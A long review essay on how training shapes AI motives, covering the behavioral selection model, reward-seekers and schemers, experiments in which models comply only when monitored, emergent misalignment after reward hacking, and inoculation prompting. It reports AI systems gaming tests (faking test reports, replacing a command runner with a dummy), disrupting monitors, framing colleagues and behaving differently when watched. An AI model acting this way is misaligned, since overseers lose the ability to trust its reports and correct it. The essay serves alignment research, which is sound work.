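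*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* turns this shared justification into a method. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what the system does. A pattern has influence if removing it would noticeably change the system's actions in many situations. The central principle is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected.

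In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some result. The result could be power in ten years or a closing bracket after every opening one. The model does not assume that a network contains a separate part for its motives.

The model combines selection with a catch-all that Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which includes the habits an AI brings from pretraining and the arguments about simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals. They compare this combination to Bayesian updating, in which evidence reweights a starting distribution.

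### A coding agent on a causal graph

The selection half is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the main example, a coding agent's actions affect which tests its code passes and how a reward model scores it, and these results determine its reward. Higher reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence over the system that the company eventually releases. Influence after release can lead to long-term power, which the system could use to get whatever it might want, such as paperclips.

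One can predict whether training favours a motive by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence after release. Reward-seekers aim at reward. Schemers aim at something further along the graph than reward, which they can get only if they keep their influence until release. A mixture of narrower drives aims at things that come before reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model.

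A system might want something that can rise with the reward without causing it, such as a high number in the file where the company logs rewards. If its best way to get that number is to pass the tests, it also raises the real reward, and training reinforces the motive. If it can edit the file directly, the real reward doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the edit. Whether training favours this motive therefore depends on what the system can do.

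An invented example shows how three motives can tie. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong and accepts only an incorrect output. The reward model gives up to five points, including one for flattering comments. A system that wants to write correct code and describe it plainly earns 9 + 4 = 13 points, while the other three can earn all 15:

| Motive | Reward in training | Offered high reward for harmful work before release | Unscored work after release |
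| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code, plainly described | 13 | Declines | Writes correct code |
| Reward-seeker | 15 | Accepts | May act as if someone could still score it |
| Schemer | 15 | Declines, to avoid losing its chance of release | Looks for safe ways to gain power |
| Mixture of narrow drives | 15 | Depends on the drives | Probably keeps flattering and satisfying tests |

Mallen and Shlegeris call the offer in the third column an honest test because the developers actually give the reward. The test can distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, but a schemer gives the same answer as the system the developers wanted.

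The motive matters because models with different motives can behave differently after release. A schemer has a reason to disable oversight once it can do so safely. A model with a mixture of drives may go on behaving much as it did in training, although some mixtures would include drives that favour seizing power. Reward-seekers are harder to predict when there is no reward to seek, but Mallen and Shlegeris think they would probably keep responding to whatever pressures they still face.

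The category of reward-seekers is also too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find similar kinds of AI plausible too. One kind wants to keep its influence over the system's future behaviour, so it would turn down the honest test to avoid being found out. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the whole group as notably safer than classic schemers in many ways, but still a cause for substantial concern.

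### Selection by developers and through memory

Mallen explained in the discussion of the essay that the model starts from selection because selection is more general than reward. For instance, developers train models on examples the models wrote, which may involve no reward. Something still determines which examples are kept, so the same method applies.

Developers also select models by testing them before release. If they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. A reward-seeker's willingness to do anything for reward helps it in training but can expose it in an honest test.

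Testing can also leave the most dangerous motives in place. Imagine 100 candidate models, of which 40 have the intended motive, 40 are reward-seekers and 20 are schemers. A test catches 90 per cent of the reward-seekers and 10 per cent of the schemers, and clears the rest. That leaves 40 intended models, 4 reward-seekers and 18 schemers. The share with the intended motive rises from 40 to 65 per cent, but the share of schemers also rises, from 20 to 29 per cent. The test was worth running, although a second round would hardly reduce the number of schemers.

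What training selects for affects how far ahead a reward-seeking system is likely to look. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders and Alex compare systems that want reward only in the current task with systems that also want it later. They argue that reinforcement learning favours the first kind, while repeated testing by developers favours systems of the second kind that protect their goals. They think the first kind is most likely and goal-protecting systems are moderately likely.

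Selection can continue without training. Some systems have a memory that every running copy can read and add to. Notes that prompt their readers to write similar notes become more common. If a note spreads by 20 per cent with each round of updates, it is 38 times as common after 20 rounds. Mallen and Shlegeris think that such a process helps explain the "MechaHitler" persona of the chatbot Grok. They also report a worry that shared memory favours schemers, since systems with long-term aims have the most reason to shape what later copies want. They call the discussion of such processes quite speculative.

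### What happens when motives tie

Selection can't favour one motive over another if both earn the same reward, so the result depends on where training starts. Geodesic's toy model of reinforcement learning gives a system three ways of thinking about a task. Ineffective thinking usually fails. Aligned and misaligned thinking succeed equally often in training, but misaligned thinking leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

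Suppose a system starts with ineffective thinking in 90 per cent of its attempts, aligned thinking in 6 per cent and misaligned thinking in 4 per cent. If training follows the exact gradient until ineffective thinking accounts for only 1 per cent, aligned thinking will account for about 91 per cent and misaligned thinking for about 8 per cent. If the system instead starts with 4 per cent aligned and 6 per cent misaligned thinking, it will end with about 8 per cent aligned and 91 per cent misaligned, and the reward curve will be identical to that of the first run.

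The two successful ways of thinking have the same advantage, so training always strengthens the more common one by a larger amount, and its small early lead grows. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two keeps growing as long as some worse option remains.

Real models may not switch between motives as cleanly as this. Geodesic also suggests that a scheming motive might do worse than the tie implies. Several motives could contribute to the same rewarded action, and if a schemer sometimes defects, its motive predicts that action slightly less well than the honest motive does. Training might then shift influence towards the honest motive, even if that motive started out weaker.

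### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, the toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with skills specific to each task, also predicts how much variety in training it takes for reward-seeking to win. Suppose a system reasons about its reward in a share p of its attempts. Its average reward on a task is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is its average reward when it reasons this way and l is its average when it relies on skills specific to the task. The difference s − l is the skill gap. Each skill also has a learnability, which is how fast it improves with practice, and a degree of transfer, which is how much practice on one task helps with another.

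On a single task, reward-seeking has to take over before the task-specific skill approaches its maximum, because after that there is little left to gain.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of variety. As with the exploit that a system rarely tries, the push towards reasoning about reward is p(1 − p) times its advantage. Suppose the advantage is 0.2 for 50 steps, a total of 10, and then disappears because the task-specific skill has caught up. Raising this reasoning from 1 per cent of attempts to half of them would take a total of about 108, so training on this one task is not enough.

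Now suppose the system trains on many such tasks at once. Each task passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other task, while the task-specific skills don't transfer at all. With N tasks, the total push is 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as large:

| Attempts that reason about reward at the start | Total needed to reach half | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 108 | about 100 |
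| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 | about 10,000 |

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it takes about ten times as many tasks to bring it out. The simulations in *Physics of RL*, which used up to 10,000 tasks, produced a relation of the same general form, close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The specific numbers of tasks mean little, because the author adjusted the similarity between tasks to keep the simulations manageable.

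The result depends heavily on how well skills transfer between tasks. If the task-specific skills transferred as well as reward-seeking does, they would catch up sooner by the same factor, and extra tasks would make no difference in this simplified version. Mallen raised a related doubt in the comments. Reasoning about reward might help a system discover and reuse good strategies, but a drive tailored to one kind of task might make the best strategies for that kind of task easier to notice and learn.

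The author acknowledges that several other assumptions are unrealistic. The model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, although real reasoning can mix them. It adds up transfer from different tasks as if the effects never overlapped, which probably exaggerates the benefit of a thousand similar tasks. It also assumes that task-specific practice doesn't improve the reward-seeking skill. If it did, reward-seeking would be easier to reach.

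The author doubts that anyone could check these assumptions in existing large training runs. Researchers could instead train small, purpose-built language models on one task at a time to measure transfer, then on several together to see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting share. Until someone does this, the link between variety and reward-seeking is a reasonable hypothesis with very little evidence.

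### Measuring what a model responds to

The contrastive-belief experiments on o3 measured reward-seeking by training copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is simpler but unreliable, as Højmark and colleagues show. Some models treated the stated preference as a trap, and GPT-5.5 identified the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style.

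Written reasoning is also an incomplete measure. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

To check their method, the researchers built three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties: one to graders, one to users and one to OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for the chosen party, kept the runs in which it did, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the model on the results. They then gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about who preferred which coding style.

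On short programming tasks, the method identified the right loyalty for all three models. When graders and users disagreed about style, for example, swapping their preferences changed the grader-loyal model's choices by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The method was also mostly right on three harder sets of tasks, but there the user-loyal model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured graders and that training had moved it towards users. That explanation is fair, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at ranking its loyalties.

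This criticism does not undermine the o3 result, because that result is about a change. The researchers compared coding styles using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of its alternative. Differences remain visible on this scale even when rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If we apply it to the broken-promise test, the gap between the two beliefs is 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

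Finding no effect would be harder to interpret. The team had to revise its documents and training method many times before the new beliefs reliably affected behaviour. In an unfamiliar model, a small gap could mean that the model doesn't care about graders or that the training didn't instil the beliefs.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) uses a simpler test of o3, in which the prompt contains an instruction about which number to output and a hint that a different answer would earn more reward. A late checkpoint from the capabilities training followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released model. The late checkpoint ignored the hint when the researchers renamed the reward as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming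 language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that doing so would be misaligned, or would lead a person to read its reasoning. In some of these cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. The released model's lower rate suggests that safety training helped, but the same post reports that more capabilities training after safety training increased reasoning about reward again.

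The discussion under the post shows that even clear reward-seeking reveals little about motives. People who saw the late checkpoint's reasoning often took it for a simple reward-seeker, but a researcher who had studied the model wrote that "we can't tell what it is". The checkpoint reasoned at such length about what its developers might really want that its reasoning supported almost any interpretation. A commenter objected that a schemer would be unlikely to take such obvious bait. The researcher replied that such misbehaviour would not delay a release, so a schemer would have little reason to avoid it.

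### Training that leaves a hidden motive in place

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested the central principle more directly by creating a tie between motives and observing how reinforcement learning affected it. They started with Kimi K2.6, an open model, and trained it on 11,298 invented documents. These gave the model the goal of helping as many people as possible over time and presented rules as means to an end. None of the documents mentioned oversight. A further 718 worked examples reinforced these traits and taught the model how monitoring works, but none showed the model behaving differently when watched.

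The researchers then put the model in three jobs where company policy conflicted with helping the user. As a sales agent, it had to recommend the paid plan to everyone, although the free one was always the better fit. The other two jobs required it to leave free-tier users' errors unfixed and to withhold its own answers on sensitive topics such as biology. A file in each environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a policy document warned that violations found under review could halt the model's deployment.

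The reward covered only task quality and compliance with the policy, and every training session was monitored, so always complying earned the same reward as complying only when monitored. Before this training, the model complied more often when monitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the job. After at most 20 training steps, the difference was 43 to 95 points. The share of compliant sessions in which the model reasoned about oversight as a means to its own ends rose from 2–26 per cent to 92–100 per cent.

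In one session before reinforcement learning, the sales agent noted that a reviewer was watching and that it could lose its deployment for recommending the free plan. It then weighed the harm of overcharging one non-profit against the help all its future users would lose if it were not deployed. This is scheming as the causal graph defines it, because the agent sought influence after release as a means to a further goal, even though that goal was kind.

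A comparison model without the implanted traits went through the same reinforcement learning. In two of the three jobs, its behaviour did not depend on monitoring. In the third it did to some extent, but the model was mostly following policy rather than reasoning about oversight. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified an existing difference. This matches Geodesic's account of ties, in which the starting mixture determines which motive takes over.

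The experiment shows that such a motive can survive and spread, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues implanted the traits deliberately and worded the tasks to elicit as much of this reasoning as possible at the start. The result replicated fully in one other open model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models they tried. It also did not extend to a separate benchmark for scheming aimed at self-preservation.

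### Does the selection model predict anything?

A theory that is compatible with reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures of habits may seem to predict very little. One commenter on the essay went further and argued that any of the three could turn out aligned or misaligned. A schemer might protect good values, for example, and a reward-seeker might carry on as before or try to seize control of its reward. On this view, developers should worry less about classifying motives and more about whether a model behaves the same way in training and after release.

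Mallen agreed that this was technically possible, but replied that schemers are still far more dangerous than systems that seek reward or something close to it. Those systems would probably behave after release much as they did in training, and their unwanted aims would be more limited. Even a schemer with good values would be a concern, because it would resist correction.

The essay supports the charge more strongly than the commenter does. Mallen and Shlegeris note that their definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behaviour, since one can always assume a separate drive for each thing a system does. They see this as an advantage because it puts goals and reflexes in one framework. It also means that no observed behaviour can refute the claim that selected motives caused it. The priors add more freedom, because if a motive that should have been selected doesn't appear, one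 can say that training never sampled it or that it was too complex.

The model is more informative about changes than about a single system. It predicts that a motive will weaken if it reduces reward in situations that training includes, and may persist if it doesn't. Suppose one in ten of the scored sessions in the sales job had looked unmonitored. A system that complied only when watched would have lost reward in those sessions, and the gap between its watched and unwatched behaviour should have shrunk. If the gap stayed the same after long training in which the system often tried both options, that would be strong evidence against the model. The prediction requires no knowledge of the architecture, and the optimizer matters only through its effect on the priors and on how far training gets.

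Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their account may fail for other reasons. Motives may depend on the path of training. A system that tries a crude hack early on and is penalized a few times may never try it again, even if a subtle version would have earned more reward. A graph of one typical training episode cannot represent this history. Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward, so they expect selection to make some motives more likely without determining which one results.

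Reflection, which the model leaves out, could matter more than either of these. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the essay, expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. A system that thinks about its own aims may revise them for reasons that never affected its reward. If many advanced AI systems took over building their successors, they might also shape a new system's motives deliberately and in fine detail, and a theory about what crude selection tends to favour would then be little help in predicting those motives. The model is therefore most useful for systems that people still train mainly through rewards and tests, and that don't yet reconsider their own goals much.

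### Choosing what to select for

The clearest advice for developers of such systems is to close gaps between the reward and what they want. In the coding example, the intended motive was two points behind, one because of a faulty test and one because of flattery. Fixing both would bring it level with its rivals, which is the best a correct reward can achieve. Developers can also close the gap by changing the training instructions to match what the reward actually favours, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

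Training with more varied rewards has mixed effects. If a company uses only a few kinds of reward, a system can get a top score with one narrow drive for each. Adding situations in which those drives lead to the wrong answer prevents this. But a reward-seeker adapts to each new situation as easily as a system with the intended motive, and if *Physics of RL* is right, broader training may even favour the reward-seeker. Developers who broaden their training should repeat the changed-belief tests as they go and not take good performance across many tasks as evidence of good motives.

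The most useful thing to vary in training may be the signs of oversight. The training in *Training Natural Schemers* could not penalize selective compliance because every session was visibly monitored. Scoring some sessions that appear unwatched would let training penalize it, provided the system can't tell that they are scored.

Designers can also score a system's individual steps instead of its results, which weakens the link between pursuing outcomes and gaining influence. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this does not change how strongly training favours schemers, because a schemer will meet whatever standard is required for release.

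Tests that play no part in training can select against motives that the reward favours, but they lose this power if developers use them carelessly. A team that keeps finding the same problem may start training on examples that closely resemble the test. The system may then learn to behave well in tests, or to recognize them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even without such training, a team that revises a model until it passes selects for any model that passes, including a competent schemer. It makes sense to reserve a few tests for the final release decision, and to use honest tests on earlier checkpoints, before a model has learned to be cautious.

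If several motives still earn the same reward after all this, developers' remaining chance to influence the result is at the start of reinforcement learning. In Geodesic's example, an initial difference between 6 and 4 per cent decided almost the whole result. Developers can sample a model before reinforcement learning to see how it explains its successful attempts, and train it further if the wrong explanation is common. They would also need a way to check that the explanations are accurate.

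## When training rewards cheating

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also become more willing to deceive people or sabotage work unrelated to programming. The general claim is that rewarding a behaviour strengthens whatever in the system produces it, so rewarding cheating can lead to other misconduct.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts early evidence from two datasets with identical answers. In 2025, Jan Betley's team fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws that users had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, an example of emergent misalignment. The team next kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the same test questions, so the difference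 must have come from the requests.

### How an update can spread

Suppose the log-odds of cheating on a coding test depend on two parameters. One affects only behavior on coding tests, while the other also affects some unrelated misconduct, such as disabling a monitor. Both have the same effect on cheating, so training on examples of cheating raises both equally.

If the model starts out cheating 1 per cent of the time and training raises this to 99 per cent, the log-odds rise by 9.2, with each of the two parameters contributing 4.6. If the unrelated misconduct started at 0.1 per cent, it rises to 9 per cent, although it never appeared in training. If cheating depended twice as strongly on the coding parameter as on the shared one, the unrelated misconduct would reach only 0.6 per cent.

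How far the effect spreads therefore depends on what the two behaviours share inside the system, which the training method does not determine. If a learner stores a separate value for each action in a table, rewarding one action has no direct effect on the others. A language model is more likely to connect cheating with other bad behaviour, because it has learned from human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too.

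### Three experiments with different results

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the claim in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or by first training it on invented documents. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to show that every test had passed. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where these tricks earned reward.

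They also gave the model six tests unrelated to those tasks. Some were questions about its goals and opinions. Others gave it a chance to disrupt a monitor, frame a colleague, or run a malicious database command in return for a chance to copy its own weights. After learning to cheat, the model misbehaved consistently across the tests. The invented documents alone did not have this effect. The misconduct decreased when they prevented the cheating, used varied safety training, or permitted cheating in the prompt. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that the model still misbehaved in some contexts after safety training.

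In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on difficult programming-contest problems, with the same three tricks available. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When information about the tricks came only from about 70,000 invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

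The misconduct that followed was uneven. These are the rates for the four Olmo runs that used invented documents:

| Run | Open questions | Questions about goals | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

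The 65 per cent is striking, but the comparison model for the 7B runs, which had the same training with the tricks disabled, also drifted towards misconduct. The increase was clearer for the 32B model, but the documents had already raised that model's misconduct score before reinforcement learning, so cheating does not account for all of its misconduct.

In June 2026, another team reported cheating that led to almost no broader misconduct. It trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by reinforcement learning alone, without telling them about any tricks. The coding tasks were more varied, and the models could not just memorize many of the tricks. Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero, apart from some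 monitor disruption that Kimi had shown before training. Adding a prompt partway through training that condemned cheating as evil did not produce broader misconduct either.

| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the tricks | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | The models' own exploration |
| Training tasks | Real company coding tasks | Contest problems with three tricks | Varied coding tasks with many tricks |
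| Other misconduct | Consistent | Mostly in two tests | Almost none |

The invented documents may encourage a model to see separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. They can't be necessary, because misconduct also followed in both earlier experiments when only the prompt described the tricks. Telling the model about the tricks in some form could still matter, since only the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment didn't do this.

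The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS 120b showed little extra misconduct after cheating in either experiment that used it, but both it and Kimi became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the 32B Olmo model's misconduct score by only about 4 percentage points, so the modest effect of reinforcement learning in that model may reflect a general resistance to misalignment.

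The effect of variety in the training tasks is harder to assess. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorized three tricks instead of learning a general tendency to cheat, and predicted that more varied tricks would cause more misconduct. The June experiment had more variety but less misconduct. Its models may have learned a collection of techniques without any change in character, but Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied.

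Some of the disagreement could also come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues found that the original scoring counted gibberish and evasive answers from small models as misaligned, so they dropped two of the six tests and used a stricter judge. They also found that a penalty on KL divergence led some models to write reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheat. These models showed less misconduct. The June experiment used no such penalty, so the penalty cannot explain its result.

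Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who studied how OpenAI's o3 reasons about graders, also ran two of Anthropic's tests on the model and found no misaligned answers. Successful cheating was rare in o3's training run, so the model had little rewarded cheating to generalize from. Together, the experiments show that rewarded cheating can cause wider misconduct, but a developer cannot predict how much from the rate of cheating alone.

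### Asking for the cheating

If the request can determine what spreads, developers can change the request instead of the reward. In a method called inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, train on the same answers as before, and remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

The instruction works by making cheating less surprising to the model. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on that answer's log-odds is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.99 if the model gives cheating a probability of 1 per cent, but only 0.1 if an instruction to cheat has already raised that probability to 90 per cent. With a smaller push, the parameters that cheating shares with other misconduct change less.

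The earlier example needs one more parameter to represent this, because a model can also learn to respond to the training prompt itself. Suppose that a prompt with fixed wording adds a third parameter, which counts only when that prompt is present and takes an equal share of the change. Training again continues until the model cheats 99 per cent of the time under its training prompt. The last two columns give the results once the prompt is gone:

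| Training prompt | Cheating before training, with the prompt | Cheating after training | Other misconduct after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| Irrelevant, fixed wording | 1% | 82% | 2.1% |
| Asks for cheating, fixed wording | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Asks for cheating, reworded each time | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |

Asking for the cheating accounts for most of the reduction, but even an irrelevant prompt helps a little.

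Two teams discovered the method independently and published it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its result. The training instructions asked for code that would work only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every training answer was a cheat. It could still learn from the cheats how to follow the format and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much less well.

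The same team used the method to reduce toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. They suggest choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between this measurement and the instruction's later effectiveness was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for toxicity, and 0.57 for both agreement with users and cheating by the model Mixtral. The method is sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

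The explanation based on surprise does not easily fit Qwen 2. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet several still protected it. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had no prior training in following instructions. It may have learned to link the instruction with the cheating during fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the instruction's meaning must still have helped it form that link.

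In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered without capitals, often in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably used French.

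They then studied emergent misalignment, using datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misconduct in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them failed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters from around 7 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and that prompts asking for the trait did better than placebo prompts.

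Researchers disagree about why the method works. Some thought permission was essential, because a model that cheats when told to is still being obedient. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about Wichers and colleagues' work, a member of the project abandoned this view. In the revised explanation, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. This fits the results on artistic taste better, because liking unusual music doesn't require permission.

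### When the model produces its own examples

Both teams tested the method only on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for cheating also causes more of it. In the earlier example of an exploit worth 0.2 more than honest work, raising its starting probability from 1 to 90 per cent increases the push towards it from 0.002 to 0.018. The prompt may reduce how far the cheating generalises, but it also makes the model learn cheating sooner.

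Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on the 7B Olmo model. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and fastest with the ones that encouraged cheating. It also disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most with those prompts, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The researchers call their results unclear, and they used a KL penalty that may have hidden some misconduct, so this is weak evidence against inoculation.

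Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to avoid the extra cheating. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct, so it cheats less often while exploring. Developers then compute the update as if the prompt had permitted misconduct.

When the system acts under one prompt and is updated under another, the usual policy gradient estimate is no longer the gradient of expected reward, because that estimate assumes the same prompt for both. A model that cheats despite a warning may also reason more deceptively than one with permission to cheat, and training would then reinforce that reasoning.

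The two methods may also need different instructions. Mallen observes that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed instructions that named the exact misconduct. One likely reason is that a model's own answers are already fairly probable under the prompt that produced them, so the instruction doesn't have to raise their probability as much as it would for answers from another model or another prompt.

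In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared inoculation with more direct remedies, which detected cheating and either penalized those attempts or gave them negative reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests and in a medical environment that partly rewarded flattery. The best remedies matched the performance of a model trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase cheating, but results varied between runs. Africa and Holmes (2026) later reviewed this work in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* and concluded that inoculation gave only partial protection.

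Vili Kohonen argues that developers should not use inoculation to reduce reward hacking, because its purpose is to stop bad lessons from spreading. This seems right where developers can fix the reward, since inoculation leaves cheating just as highly rewarded. But they cannot fix loopholes they haven't found. Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

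### Misconduct that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation relies on ordinary prompts differing from the training prompt, so the behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues had noticed that some prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt could do this without asking for anything bad. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" prompt while training it on insecure code, and it could then misbehave when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

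An experiment with a hidden persona gave the most extreme result. The training data mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers inoculated ten other models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1 per cent of answers. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

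Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time if it had been trained on its own trivia answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. Prompts that were only similar to the training prompt had no effect when the trivia answers were its own. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

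Other common remedies have the same weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and it appeared safe on standard questions even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when a prompt asked for answers formatted like code, a model gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time, although only 20 per cent of its data was insecure code. Developers should therefore test a model with prompts that resemble its training data, including harmless and opposite versions of any inoculation prompt.

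A fixed training prompt can also make inoculation look more effective than it is. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven earlier set-ups and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey. In several set-ups these prompts also weakened the unwanted trait, as one would expect from the second row of the worked example. The model had learned to behave differently when the prompt was present, regardless of the prompt's content. In the test with capitalized Spanish, however, irrelevant prompts did not weaken either trait.

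This kind of learning can suppress useful traits too. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in playful French and inoculated it against playfulness, the model lost much of its French as well. Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But in most of the other set-ups, rewording brought back much of the unwanted trait. Riché and Warncke still think most of the effect is genuine when inoculation works well. An irrelevant prompt of similar length is an easy control to run, and developers should also measure whether the model has kept the skill they wanted.

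For some tasks, suppressing a behaviour is not enough. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims about mathematics. After inoculation, the models rarely corrected those claims, because the method does not teach a better answer.

### Prompts made from invented words

If ordinary words can bring the misconduct back, one possible fix is to use a word that nobody can type. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new symbol to a model's vocabulary. They first trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode marked by this symbol and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with the symbol in the prompt.

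Without the symbol, a 120-billion-parameter model had a broad misalignment rate of 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a model without this preparation. But a prompt containing the ordinary word "quarantine" raised the rate to 37 per cent. Ordinary inoculation prompts prevented broad misconduct about as well, and dangerous advice better. The method was also hard to tune. It worked best with 300 million tokens of documents, became less effective with more, and did not work reliably on a smaller model.

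When reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice, the most varied set of documents prevented broad misconduct in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions, adding such instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misconduct. The model had learned to misbehave partly in response to the format, which was another regular feature of the training prompts.

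Africa and Holmes instead gave the new symbol a meaning by training on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, changing only the two lists of numbers in the model that represent the symbol. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of harmful examples, with the symbol as the whole system prompt, and clean examples under other prompts. Before deployment they deleted the symbol so that users could not enter it.

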